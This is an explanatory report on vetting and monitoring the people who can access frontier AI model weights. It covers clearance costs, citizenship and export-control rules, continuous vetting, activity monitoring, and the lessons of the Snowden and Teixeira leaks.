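Clearing everyone at a company with 2,000 vetted employees and 300 recruits a year could cost $100 million a year in idle time alone, as recruits wait for their clearances. A 5 percent pay premium for cleared staff could add $50 million. The company could avoid most of the idle time by letting recruits start on ordinary work, but if they can do that work without a clearance, there is little reason to require one.

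### Universities and independent researchers

A university group that wants to study a model's weights would pay the same fees from a much smaller budget. Vetting six people would cost $36,000 at the High Tier price, or about $67,000 for Tier 5 investigations at the nuclear regulator's rate. A large grant could cover the lower sum, but it would use up much of a small one.

The wait is a bigger problem. A postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract would spend 243 days, a third of the contract, waiting for clearance. A company can give a recruit other work in the meantime, but a research group's grant usually pays for only one project. The group could apply for clearances before its funding began, but then it would have to name its staff before it knew whether it could pay them.

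Even a rich university could not just buy the investigations, because it would also need an agency to sponsor the group and an approved place to work. Universities that do classified research already have these, but most AI groups are not in that part of the university. An industry representative asked DCSA, through NISPPAC, to stop putting universities through a copy of the corporate clearance process. Small companies also have trouble getting approved space. MITRE found that many subcontractors waited months to use another organisation's secure rooms, even when they and their staff held the right clearances.

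Congress has tried to make classified work cheaper. A 2025 defence law set up a pilot scheme that lets small contractors and universities do Secret and Top Secret work on a commercial provider's systems instead of building their own facilities. The scheme might suit a group that studies model weights, if the provider had enough computing power to run a frontier model and an agency agreed that the work was classified.

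An independent researcher has no comparable route. According to DCSA's *FAQs*, a contractor's clearance generally lasts only while the person works continuously for a cleared contractor and can reasonably be expected to need classified information. Someone who works alone has no cleared employer, so she cannot get a clearance at any price. She would have to join a cleared institution, but she may work alone so that she can criticise such institutions freely.

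The AI company could pay for private vetting of outside researchers instead. At roughly $5,000 a person, checking 50 researchers would cost $250,000, half the assumed yearly cost of one employee. But the company would then choose who examines its product, and it might find reasons to reject its harshest critics. The government or an independent body could fund the checks and choose the researchers. The company would still have to decide whether to send them the weights or have them work on its own machines. Working on the company's machines would spare a small group the cost of a secure room and the computers needed to run the model.

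## Researchers who are not citizens

Maya could apply for a clearance because she had become a US citizen, but a Canadian colleague with the same job and an equally clean record could not. Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, limits eligibility for access to classified information to US citizens, with one narrow exception.

The exception is a Limited Access Authorization. An agency with a compelling reason may give one to a non-citizen with special expertise, but only for the project or contract that needs that expertise. Under the order, the person can see nothing more sensitive than the US government would release to their home country, and investigators must be able to examine the last ten years of their life. The regulation for contractors caps this access at Secret and excludes nuclear weapons data, codes and intelligence information.

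The Canadian could work on a model's weights if the government classified them as Secret and was willing to release them to Canada, but not if it classified them as Top Secret. A Chinese citizen would have no realistic chance at either level. The exception suits a rare specialist, but an AI company might need it for a large part of its research department.

These rules apply to government secrets, so a company that vets people for access to its own unclassified weights can give the Canadian the same questionnaire and interviews as Maya. It generally can't copy the citizens-only rule. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers to reject most permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum for not being citizens, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. People on temporary visas lack that protection, but civil-rights law still forbids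 employers to choose among them by national origin. A complete bar on foreign staff would therefore need government action.

Citizenship doesn't guarantee a clearance either, because adjudicators also weigh a citizen's foreign relatives and contacts, as they would Maya's brother. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national project to build superhuman AI would require, the Chinese Communist Party is known to use people with family or financial ties to China as sources, including US citizens. Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) report in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* that Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI's national security team called in April 2026 for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign AI workers. Faster citizenship would let more researchers apply for clearances, but adjudicators would still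 weigh their relatives abroad.

### How many researchers the rule affects

AI companies do not publish how many of their employees lack US citizenship. The usual figures cover leading AI researchers in general and do not measure citizenship. The first comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The other two come from the think tank MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which used undergraduate degrees to estimate where researchers came from.

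| Figure | Whom it describes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About 70% | Leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 who were born or educated abroad (CSET) | Just Security |
| 38%, up from 29% five years earlier | Authors at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, who took their first degree in China (MacroPolo) | Just Security |
| Nearly 50% | Roughly the top fifth of AI researchers, who took their first degree in China (MacroPolo) | AI Frontiers |

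The 70 percent figure overstates how many people a citizenship rule would exclude. It includes naturalised citizens such as Maya, and by its wording it could include Americans who studied abroad. Classifying people by undergraduate degree counts a Chinese citizen who went to college in California as American, and someone who left Beijing after graduating and has been a US citizen for 20 years as Chinese.

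The two MacroPolo figures probably describe different groups. In an earlier edition of the tracker, based on papers from 2022, people educated in China made up 47 percent of top researchers worldwide and 38 percent of those at US institutions. Just Security may have applied the American share to authors everywhere. If so, 38 percent is the more relevant number for an American laboratory. Just Security also states that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers work at US institutions. That is implausible unless it refers to a small elite, because Chinese universities and companies employ a great many China-educated researchers.

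The invented company has 400 researchers who work directly on its models. If 70 percent of them, or 280, were born or educated abroad, and half of those 280 have become citizens, the other 140 could not get a clearance. If only a quarter have become citizens, 210 could not. A real company can make a better estimate, because US employers record every new employee's citizenship or immigration status on Form I-9.

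### The letters of June 2026

The Information reported, according to Just Security, that Trump administration officials considered barring foreign employees of US laboratories from access to frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order on AI issued on 2 June 2026.

On 12 June the Commerce Department went further and told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, its most advanced models. The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping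 US Order* (2026) reported the next day.

Before the order, Amazon had raised concerns about ways around the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The order did not follow a leak by foreign staff. Mayer Brown describes the danger as access to the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code that exploits them. Foreign researchers lost access to models that some of them had presumably helped to build, because the department chose a restriction based on nationality.

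Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, use Mythos 5 again, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter, which also covered access by foreign people inside the United States.

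Lawyers doubt that the department had the power to do this. It had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review raises the question of whether a company exports anything when a foreign user types a question and a model replies. Mayer Brown notes that the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

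That dispute matters less for weights, because an employee who can copy them receives the technology itself, which is much closer to an ordinary export than a chatbot's reply is. But the government doesn't currently enforce a general control on weights, because the Trump administration decided not to enforce the January 2025 rule that covered them. A company can therefore probably let a foreign engineer read its weights without a licence, unless the department sends it a letter like Anthropic's.

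Congress has not clarified the law since. The Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access to controlled technology, was still pending when Nvidia's chief executive prepared to testify to Congress in December, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In November lawmakers concentrated on chip sales to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The October arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in a conference room, revived the argument about foreign staff. It is unclear whether officials still want to bar such staff from frontier models.

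### Technology control plans

Makers of aircraft and computer chips have employed foreign engineers around controlled technology for decades. US law treats showing such technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. Companies manage the risk with a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may reach the technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

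Khawam and Schnabel, writing for Just Security, want AI laboratories to adopt technology control plans. A company would first identify the jobs that could expose someone to controlled technology. It would then vet foreign staff in proportion to their access, with the deepest checks for the few who could move raw weights. When a job required a licence, the company would apply for one and keep the employee away from the controlled work until officials decided. Each application covers one person and includes their résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. They may approve the application on condition that the company follows its control plan.

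Nationality still affects whether a company needs a licence and whether it can get one. Existing exceptions let companies share some controlled technology with citizens of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. A separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, covers weapons data, and the government's policy under these rules is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens. A laboratory can't always predict whether a model's answer will contain weapons data, so Khawam and Schnabel would keep some employees out of tests designed to draw it out, while letting them work with models in general.

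Export law and the clearance system divide people differently. Export law treats permanent residents like citizens, and the clearance system does not.

| Employee | Clearance | Deemed-export rules |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalised citizen with a brother at a Chinese state laboratory | May apply; the brother is the main issue | Do not apply |
| Saudi citizen with a green card | Limited Access Authorization at most | Do not apply |
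| Canadian on a work visa | Limited Access Authorization at most | Apply, but often require no licence |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | None in practice | Apply; often require a licence, which is refused for weapons data |

Alfozan is a Saudi citizen with a green card, so a control plan that screened only people who count as foreign under export law would not have covered him. A laboratory that used such a plan to protect weights would have to extend it to permanent residents. Maya's case suggests including citizens with close foreign ties as well.

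The screening test has a weakness too, because it could exclude almost the same people as a nationality bar. Khawam and Schnabel borrow it from a part of the arms regulations that deals mainly with foreign companies whose employees hold several nationalities. Under that provision, nationality alone is not a reason to refuse access, and employees are screened instead for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. But those contacts include continuing contact with a country's nationals, so any Chinese researcher who phones her parents has them. To avoid rejecting everyone with such contacts, a company would have to judge each person's relatives individually, as an adjudicator does.

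### Whether citizenship predicts leaking

Supporters of a bar make an argument that is hard to answer: American investigators can't properly vet someone who recently arrived from China, because they can't interview former neighbours in Shanghai or trust the local police file. China's National Intelligence Law also obliges Chinese citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (IANS, 2026) reports that Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee cited that law when they urged the Energy Department to limit Chinese citizens' access to the national laboratories. They pointed to more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal 2025 and introduced a bill, the GATE Act, to restrict access. Each visit was an opportunity to steal, but the total doesn't show how often anyone did.

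Officials in the Trump administration have also called the employment of Chinese citizens at AI companies a vulnerability, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. The known cases in the industry involve both citizens and non-citizens. The former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for China is a Chinese citizen. Alfozan is charged with illegal recording, not with stealing secrets or acting for a foreign government. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, of spying for Saudi Arabia while he worked at Twitter. Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid him hundreds of thousands of dollars for private information about its critics.

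A handful of cases can't establish a rate, because nobody has published how many citizens and non-citizens had the same access. Snowden and Teixeira are Americans, but the government gives clearances to almost nobody else, so their cases don't allow a comparison either. The Manhattan Project is a better test, since it employed many foreign scientists. Enrico Fermi remained an Italian citizen until 1944. Of the best-known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs was a German-born British subject, while Theodore Hall and David Greenglass were born in New York.

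Broader counts do suggest that foreign ties raise the risk. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted people convicted of espionage and related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019, and found that about 60 percent were foreign-born. Since immigrants were roughly an eighth of the population, a foreign-born resident was about ten times as likely to be convicted as someone born in the country. This figure is a poor guide to the risk at an AI company because it includes crimes such as illegal exports and counts naturalised citizens, whom a citizenship rule would let in. Part of the gap may also exist because investigators look harder at immigrants.

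The value of a bar depends heavily on this ratio. Let f be the share of non-citizens among the people who can reach the weights, and r the number of times likelier a non-citizen is to leak them. If the company replaced every non-citizen with a citizen of ordinary risk, it would avoid this share of the leaks it could otherwise expect from insiders:

share avoided = f(r − 1) / (1 + f(r − 1))

If 140 of the invented company's 400 researchers are not citizens and all 40 of its administrators are, f is about 0.32.

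| How much likelier a non-citizen is to leak | Expected leaks avoided by a bar |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 0% |
| Twice as likely | 24% |
| Five times | 56% |
| Ten times | 74% |

At the high end, a bar on non-citizens would prevent most insider leaks, so the idea shouldn't be dismissed as mere prejudice. But the table doesn't account for how foreign services would react. If they could no longer place or recruit foreign employees, they would put more effort into recruiting citizens. A bar also wouldn't stop an impostor who claims to be American. According to Constantin, Anthropic's stock-market filing mentions applicants with false identities and also warns that foreign governments could put pressure on staff after they join.

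A single ratio for all non-citizens also hides large differences among them. There is little reason to expect a Canadian to leak more often than an American, while a researcher with close family in China may be easier to coerce whatever her citizenship. A company that examined each person's ties could remove much of the extra risk and lose far fewer people than if it barred all non-citizens. It would still have trouble assessing recent arrivals whose past it could not check. Making them wait before they could reach weights would be milder than a permanent bar, and the ten-year rule for Limited Access Authorizations is a precedent. Alfozan would have met a ten-year requirement, since he had lived in the United States for more than a decade when OpenAI hired him.

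### Who would do the work

Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* warned that if the June order became general policy, companies might be unable to develop frontier models legally, because so many people who work on them are foreign. This warning is too strong if the government grants licences or exemptions, as it did for Anthropic's staff after two weeks. But a company that needed 140 individual licences would lose some of its researchers' work while officials decided.

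The argument that a bar would help America's rivals rests partly on China's recruiting. Khawam and Schnabel cite Qiming, a Chinese talent programme, and note that Beijing also pursues leading researchers with no ties to China. The best-known precedent is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The US government revoked his clearance in 1950 on suspicion of Communist sympathies. He returned to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. But he was exceptional, and his case doesn't show how many ordinary researchers would leave.

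Recent departures suggest that researchers may stay in the country if another American employer will hire them. VietTimes' *Cựu kỹ sư OpenAI cáo buộc Anthropic* reports that Yao Shunyu, who worked on one of Anthropic's Claude models, moved to Google DeepMind in 2025, partly because of what he considered anti-Chinese statements by Anthropic. A former OpenAI engineer has claimed that Anthropic dislikes hiring Chinese people, although the company has reportedly hired several graduates of a university in Wuhan this year. If one company excluded foreign staff, its American competitors would probably hire most of them. A nationwide bar on foreign staff would close those jobs too, and more people would go abroad.

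The company would lose much less if the bar covered only the 40 people who administer the stored weights, because it could recruit cleared administrators from defence contractors. The 400 researchers would be much harder to replace, so the case for a narrow bar depends on whether a company can prevent them from accessing the weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote this autumn that his company had begun to require computer clusters with strict access controls for its most sensitive training and for running its most advanced models. He said the clusters were designed to make stealing weights much harder.

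Barring noncitizen researchers who already work at an AI company could also spread the knowledge the bar was meant to protect. They would take what they know about how the company designs and trains its models to their next employer. If the government barred them from every frontier laboratory in the United States, some would go to work in China.

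## Continuous vetting after access is granted

A background investigation covers an applicant's life only up to the day it closes. A year later the applicant might owe money to a casino, and without further checks the adjudicator who granted the clearance would not know.

The government used to recheck clearance holders by repeating the investigation, every five years for Top Secret. By 2017 a backlog had stretched the interval to six years for Top Secret and ten for Secret, according to Jones in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*. If someone's troubles begin at a random point in those longer cycles, the next investigation starts on average three years later for Top Secret and five years later for Secret.

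The Performance Accountability Council reports a DCSA estimate that automated checks now reveal problems three years earlier for people in high-risk posts and seven years earlier for those in moderate-risk posts. The first figure fits a six-year reinvestigation cycle. The second is harder to explain, because even instant detection would save only about five years on average in a ten-year cycle. Late reinvestigations may account for the difference, but the council doesn't explain how DCSA made the estimate. Both figures cover only problems that leave a record.

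### The end of the periodic reinvestigation

The 1995 executive order that limits clearances to citizens also requires periodic reinvestigations, and no president has repealed that requirement. A second order added continuous evaluation in January 2017. In February 2020 ODNI and the Office of Personnel Management told agencies that people enrolled in a good enough continuous vetting programme would count as reinvestigated. Jones explains that this guidance let officials end the cycle of periodic reinvestigations without a new order or regulation.

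Agencies scheduled 7,716 reinvestigations between January and March 2025 and only 73 between April and June 2026. On 19 May 2026, DCSA (2026) announced that contractors' staff no longer needed them, and at the end of June it stopped offering them for almost everyone else. ExecutiveGov reports that contractors' staff must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level. Agencies still order some reinvestigations to resolve serious problems that the automated checks find.

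Continuous vetting is faster than the old system, but it drops a useful step. A Top Secret reinvestigation included interviews with the clearance holder's colleagues and neighbours. Now an investigator will probably interview colleagues only if an alert or one of the holder's own answers gives a reason to.

### From enrolment to suspension

Continuous vetting starts when an agency enrols a cleared person, using the releases she signed with her questionnaire. Officials then have to make sure she stays enrolled. In January 2026 a software update made the Defense Department's clearance database wrongly list some people as unenrolled, according to DCSA's *DISS Update* (2026). DCSA corrected the records within about a week.

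Computers then compare her details with criminal, financial, travel, terrorism and public records. The financial records include credit reports and banks' reports of suspicious transactions, and the public records include court judgments and bankruptcies. Agencies may also look at public social media posts, but ClearanceJobs Blog says most have avoided this, partly because they lack the people and expertise.

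How quickly a check finds a problem depends on who creates the record. Lenders usually report to credit bureaus once a month, so a missed payment may take weeks to appear. An arrest can show up much sooner through the FBI's Rap Back service, which keeps the employee's fingerprints on file and notifies the agency if police later submit matching prints. Without Rap Back, an agency learns about an arrest only when it next searches for one. Rap Back misses arrests when police take no fingerprints, or when a foreign force makes the arrest and doesn't report it. The council planned to start enrolling contractors in March 2026.

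When a record matches a clearance holder, an analyst has to decide whether the resulting alert matters. The analyst checks whether the record belongs to the right person, since two people can share a name and birth date, and whether the clearance holder has already reported the event. The analyst may close a minor alert at once, but for a serious one asks the clearance holder for an explanation or documents, and may order a new investigation of that issue.

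An adjudicator then applies the same 13 guidelines as for a new applicant. The clearance holder may keep her clearance, keep it on conditions or lose it, and the agency can suspend her access before it reaches a final decision. If she works for a contractor, the company must cut off her access, debrief her and change any lock combinations she knew, according to *When Continuous Vetting Flags Your Cleared Employee*, a guide for employers on the ClearedJobs.Net site.

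### What the alert figures show

At a public meeting in September 2026, a DCSA official said how many of the 4.18 million people under continuous vetting were contractor employees. ClearanceJobs reported the number as about 984,000, while *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reported about 948,000. One of them probably transposed two digits, but either number is roughly a quarter of the total.

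The council publishes a chart of alerts without the values, so Jones measured the bars for the most recent quarters. The same method reproduced the two earlier figures that Czyz gave Congress.

| Period | New alerts needing review |
|---|---|
| Typical quarter in fiscal 2023 | 30,000 |
| April to June 2025 | more than 100,000 |
| July to September 2025 | about 125,000 |
| October to December 2025 | about 50,000 |
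| January to March 2026 | about 53,000 |

The council has not explained why the number fell by more than half in late 2025. It reported about 1.13 new alerts per quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, 4.18 million people would produce about 47,000 alerts a quarter, which is close to Jones's reading for the same period.

These alerts concern matters the government did not already know about. The council's chart has a separate bar for alerts about events that the person or someone else had already reported. That bar has no numbers either, so there is no official figure for the share of alerts that contained new information.

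Most alerts are probably about ordinary troubles. Jamison reports that the Department of Homeland Security rated 92 percent of its alerts low-risk, 6 percent medium-risk and 2 percent high-risk. The department handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter, about two per employee, so it must be counting far more minor matches than DCSA does, and its percentages may not apply elsewhere.

No agency appears to publish the number of clearances withdrawn because of alerts. Without that number, nobody outside government can tell how often continuous vetting removes someone dangerous. The data are also weak. GAO found that 86 percent of the continuous vetting statistics it checked for one quarter of 2024 were inaccurate or incomplete.

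At DCSA's alert rate, the hypothetical AI company could expect about five new alerts a quarter among the 440 people who can reach its weights, and about one every seven months among its 40 custodians. Well-paid researchers would probably trigger fewer alerts about debt and more about foreign travel. One security officer could handle that many.

### Alerts that nobody resolves

The Performance Accountability Council's risk-management goal includes continuous vetting and the new investigation standards. The council rated the goal "Poor" for April to June 2026, the third quarter of fiscal 2026, meaning work on it is falling well short of targets or deadlines. The council had lowered the rating from "Fair" a quarter earlier because agencies were enrolling people too slowly, and it now also blames delays in improving the checks.

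The poor rating applies less to cleared staff. By June agencies had enrolled 78 percent of everyone they vet, and most of the rest did not handle secrets. Only 54 percent of people in public-trust jobs with no national security role were enrolled, nine months after the deadline for enrolling them all. According to GAO, the council says all national security staff are already enrolled, but they are on an intermediate version of the checks. The full version, which should search more sources, depends on the government's delayed computer system and is due in fiscal 2028.

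Unresolved alerts are a bigger concern for cleared staff. Pending follow-up investigations, which also lengthen the queue for applicants, tripled to 27,000 in the same quarter. DCSA has no agreed deadline for resolving contractors' alerts. LaToya Coleman of the defence contractor MANTECH told officials in September that open alerts had kept some employees in her industry from moving to new jobs or programmes.

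Some people with open alerts still work in trusted positions. For months, an employee flagged by mistake can't change projects, while a risky employee keeps her access. DCSA says it has trouble reaching some people, especially those who have changed employers. The company's security officer would often know where they are, but DCSA sometimes brings that officer in late.

Companies can also have trouble finding out what an alert is about. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*, an article reposted by the National Association of Federal Veterinarians, reports that 35 percent of respondents to a GAO survey had trouble getting information about an alert on an employee. Federal News Network has described proposals to share this information with contractors' security officers for use in their insider-threat programmes. Agencies want employees to be able to appeal if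 anyone uses it against them. An AI company that relied on government vetting could employ a custodian of its model weights who had an open alert, and not know the reason for the alert.

### Record checks, colleagues' reports and activity monitoring

People often use "monitoring" for three different activities. Continuous vetting searches records of a person's life outside work. Reporting comes from colleagues and supervisors who notice worrying behaviour, and from cleared people themselves, who must report certain events in their own lives. User activity monitoring records what someone does on the organisation's systems, such as which files they open, copy or send. Federal policy requires agencies to monitor user activity on classified networks, but this isn't part of a clearance, and the analyst who reviews Maya's credit record doesn't see what she does on those networks.

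The table estimates how well each activity would reveal three events that matter to an AI company, and how soon.

| Event | Record checks | Reports by people | User activity monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of loyalty | Seldom; weeks or months later, if money or travel leaves a trace | Sometimes; days to months later, if she confides in someone | Seldom; only if she starts opening files she doesn't need |
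| Grievance | Almost never | Often; within days or weeks, if a colleague speaks up | Sometimes, if the company reads messages |
| Bulk copy of weights | Never | Rarely, unless someone sees her do it | Within minutes, if alarms work and someone responds |

Record checks miss the things an AI company most needs to detect, such as an employee's resentment or the copying of files at work. The first investigation also misses resentment. Record checks can still reveal pressures that sometimes precede a betrayal, such as heavy debt, and they cost the government's customers less than $100 a person each year.

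Colleagues see far more, but they have to be willing to report it. Some members of Jack Teixeira's unit noticed suspicious behaviour and did not report it. People hesitate to damage a friend's career over behaviour such as a bad mood, which usually has an innocent explanation.

Staff are more willing to report outsiders than colleagues. Cleared companies and their employees sent DCSA more than 22,000 reports of suspicious contacts in fiscal 2025, from which it identified about 2,900 incidents of foreign entities seeking sensitive information or technology, according to Mondaq's *Defense Counterintelligence And Security Agency Report Reveals Threats To U.S. Cleared Industry*. Experts with clearances were the most common target, in 28 percent of incidents. About 15 percent of the approaches came through academic résumés, a channel familiar to AI researchers who take on interns. These reports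 can warn a company that someone is trying to recruit its staff before anyone's loyalty has changed, but an employee who accepts an offer won't report it.

User activity monitoring is the only one of the three that can reveal a copy while it is happening, and the time available is short. For one terabyte of weights over a fast internal connection of 10 gigabits a second:

8,000 gigabits / 10 gigabits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

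Homeland Security takes an average of 13 days to review an alert from its record checks. A company that reads its activity logs only the next morning will learn who took the weights only after they are gone. Monitoring can stop the copying only if an alarm prompts a person or program to act at once, or if technical limits make copying much slower.

### What a laboratory could do alone

An AI company could start user activity monitoring now, on its own machines, with its employees' written consent. Many companies already log access to sensitive files. The main difficulty is distinguishing theft from ordinary work. Suppose 440 researchers each move ten large model files a day, and the monitoring system falsely flags 1 percent of those transfers. Security staff would get 44 false alarms a day and would soon stop taking them seriously. If only the 40 custodians could move the files, there would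 be four false alarms a day, and someone could check each one. The company should also keep the logs where custodians can't edit them, because custodians run the servers.

The company could also require the staff with the most access to report foreign approaches, outside work and serious debts, and have supervisors review these employees every year, as the Energy Department does for people who handle nuclear weapons. None of this needs a government database. The company could go further than the government by promising to decide within a day whether someone keeps access during an investigation, and to finish the investigation within, say, 30 days. It could keep paying the person and give them other work in the meantime, so that colleagues would feel less guilty about reporting them.

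The record checks are much harder for a company to copy. Commercial firms sell continuing searches of court records, and a company can check an employee's credit with her permission. California allows employers to check credit only for certain jobs, though these include many with access to trade secrets. Employers there generally may not count an arrest against someone if it did not lead to a conviction, but they may ask about a charge awaiting trial. The company can't see border records, terrorism watchlists or banks' reports of suspicious transactions, and it would need legal authority to use Rap Back. A partnership under the White House memorandum of June 2026 might let an agency search these on its behalf.

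| Part of the system | Can a company do it alone? |
|---|---|
| User activity monitoring | Yes, on its own systems |
| Duty to report contacts, outside work and debts | Yes, within privacy and employment law |
| Yearly review by a supervisor | Yes |
| Updated questionnaire | Yes, but it can't check the answers against government files |
| Court and credit monitoring | Partly |
| Rap Back, travel, terrorism and suspicious-transaction records | No |

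### What staff would object to

Few engineers would object to logs on the servers that hold the weights, because they already expect their employer to know who opens such valuable files. They are more likely to object if the company examines their lives outside work or reads their messages for signs of discontent.

Monitoring staff for grievances is the hardest of these measures to defend. A program that scans messages for discontent would soon flag employees who think their company is neglecting safety. California protects staff at the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks, and federal labour law protects most employees who discuss pay and conditions with each other. A company that used monitoring to find such people would break the law, and staff would stop speaking openly if they even suspected it. The company would then lose reports from colleagues, which reveal grievances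 better than software does.

Continuous vetting would also be unfair to researchers with families abroad, who travel more and have more foreign contacts to report. They would face more questions than their colleagues even if they were no more likely to steal anything. A company could reduce this unfairness by asking everyone with the same access the same questions and recording why it pursued each case.

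A company could answer some of these objections by giving alerts to a small security team that has no say over pay or promotion, deleting alerts that reveal no problem, and letting employees see and challenge anything used against them. That last measure would need an exception for suspected spies. Staff would have to trust the company not to apply the exception too broadly, so the company might ask someone outside management to approve each use.

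## Snowden, Teixeira and other cleared insiders who leaked

Edward Snowden had passed polygraph tests and a reinvestigation before he gave journalists files from the National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. Jack Teixeira had held a Top Secret clearance for only seven or eight months when he began posting military secrets to an online chat group. Officials later reviewed both at length, so the two cases are the best public evidence of where clearance vetting fails. Other cases have thinner public records but help show which failures are common.

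### Edward Snowden

The fullest official account of Snowden's case is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). Critics dispute parts of it, but its description of his vetting comes mostly from CIA and NSA records.

A University of Maryland research centre sponsored Snowden's first Top Secret clearance in 2005 so that he could work at its front desk. The only point investigators found against him was that a woman who knew him did not recommend him for access to secrets. A counsellor he had seen recommended him without reservations for a position of trust, and he passed a polygraph.

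The CIA hired Snowden as a junior computer technician in 2006 and posted him abroad the next year. His supervisor there recorded six counselling sessions about his behaviour between October 2007 and April 2008. Later that year he flew home against orders, and his supervisors recommended that he not return to the post. In January 2009 the agency filed a "fitness for duty" report on him. It uses these reports to find out whether an employee has a medical problem that affects their work.

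By then Snowden was applying to Perot Systems, an NSA contractor. On 31 March 2009 NSA security staff looked him up in the intelligence agencies' shared clearance database. They found nothing against him and approved him a week later. The CIA's entry about him reached the database too late for that check, and a fault then kept the database from alerting the NSA to it. The House Intelligence Committee thought it unclear whether the NSA would have acted differently if it had known about the entry.

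The CIA did act on the entry. In 2010 Dell, which had bought Perot, tried to move Snowden to a job supporting the CIA's computers, and the CIA refused him access to its information. Dell put him on leave for three months until it found him work that needed no clearance. But in early 2012 he went back to NSA work for Dell, as a systems administrator in Hawaii. Before he moved, his first counterintelligence polygraph was inconclusive, and he passed a second.

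A good reinvestigation would have told the NSA what the CIA knew about Snowden. USIS, a contractor later accused of submitting unfinished files, completed his reinvestigation in May 2011 and reported nothing against him. In August 2013 the government's counterintelligence office reviewed that work and called it incomplete. The investigators had not tried to verify his CIA employment or speak to his CIA supervisors, and they had not checked his account of a past security violation he had reported. The only character references they spoke to were the two he had named, his mother and his girlfriend.

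Snowden's job in Hawaii resembled that of someone who looks after an AI company's model weights, since he ran systems that held secrets he had no need to read. In June 2012 he installed a software update that crashed several NSA servers. When a manager complained by email, he replied to everyone and copied in a senior executive, and another manager rebuked him for it. According to the House Intelligence Committee, he began copying files in bulk on 12 July, about three weeks later.

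The NSA's alarms did not detect Snowden's copying because moving large numbers of files was part of his job. A fellow administrator noticed that he was using far more storage than others and asked why, but Snowden gave an answer that fitted his duties. Several colleagues let him use their credentials, which gave him access to files that his own did not. One of those colleagues later lost his clearance and resigned.

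In March 2013 Snowden moved to another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, for a job with wider access. In May he told his supervisor he needed medical leave, then flew to Hong Kong. Booz Allen started looking for him on 3 June and reported him to NSA security on 5 June, almost eleven months after he began copying files. The Guardian published the first article based on those files the same day.

Nobody outside Snowden's circle knows exactly how much he took. The House Intelligence Committee's *Intel Committee Releases Declassified Snowden Report* (2016) estimates that he took 1.5 million classified documents. By August 2016 the press had published or cited fewer than 1,500 documents, less than 0.1 percent of that estimate.

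The committee concluded that fairly simple controls, such as requiring two people to approve certain transfers, would have prevented the theft or greatly reduced it. Those controls would have worked regardless of what the reinvestigation had found.

### Disputes over the House review

In *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*, the journalist Barton Gellman attacked the short summary that the committee released in September 2016. Gellman acknowledges that he is one of the four journalists who received Snowden's files. The committee had called Snowden a "serial exaggerator and fabricator", partly because it believed that he had never earned the high-school equivalency diploma he claimed, and that he had blamed broken legs for his Army discharge when he had shin splints. Gellman replied that he had seen the state's test report, which gave the diploma's date and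 number, and Army papers that recorded stress fractures in both legs. He also pointed out that senior intelligence officials could only guess how many documents Snowden had stolen, and that one of them said the government assumed he took everything he could reach. The figure of 1.5 million documents is therefore closer to a maximum than a count.

In the longer version it released that December, the committee still said it had found no sign of a diploma, but added in a footnote that an associate of Snowden's claimed to have seen the records. Snowden called the report "rifled with obvious falsehoods", according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is "Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods"* (2016). The Intercept is hardly neutral either, since two of its founders had received his files. The Federation of American Scientists' *Snowden Aftermath* criticized the congressional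 overseers for missing a chance to examine their own performance.

The committee's interviews are also weak evidence about Snowden's character and motives. It didn't interview him, and it avoided speaking to his colleagues directly so as not to interfere with a future trial. Instead, its staff spoke to officials who had read reports of other people's interviews with those colleagues.

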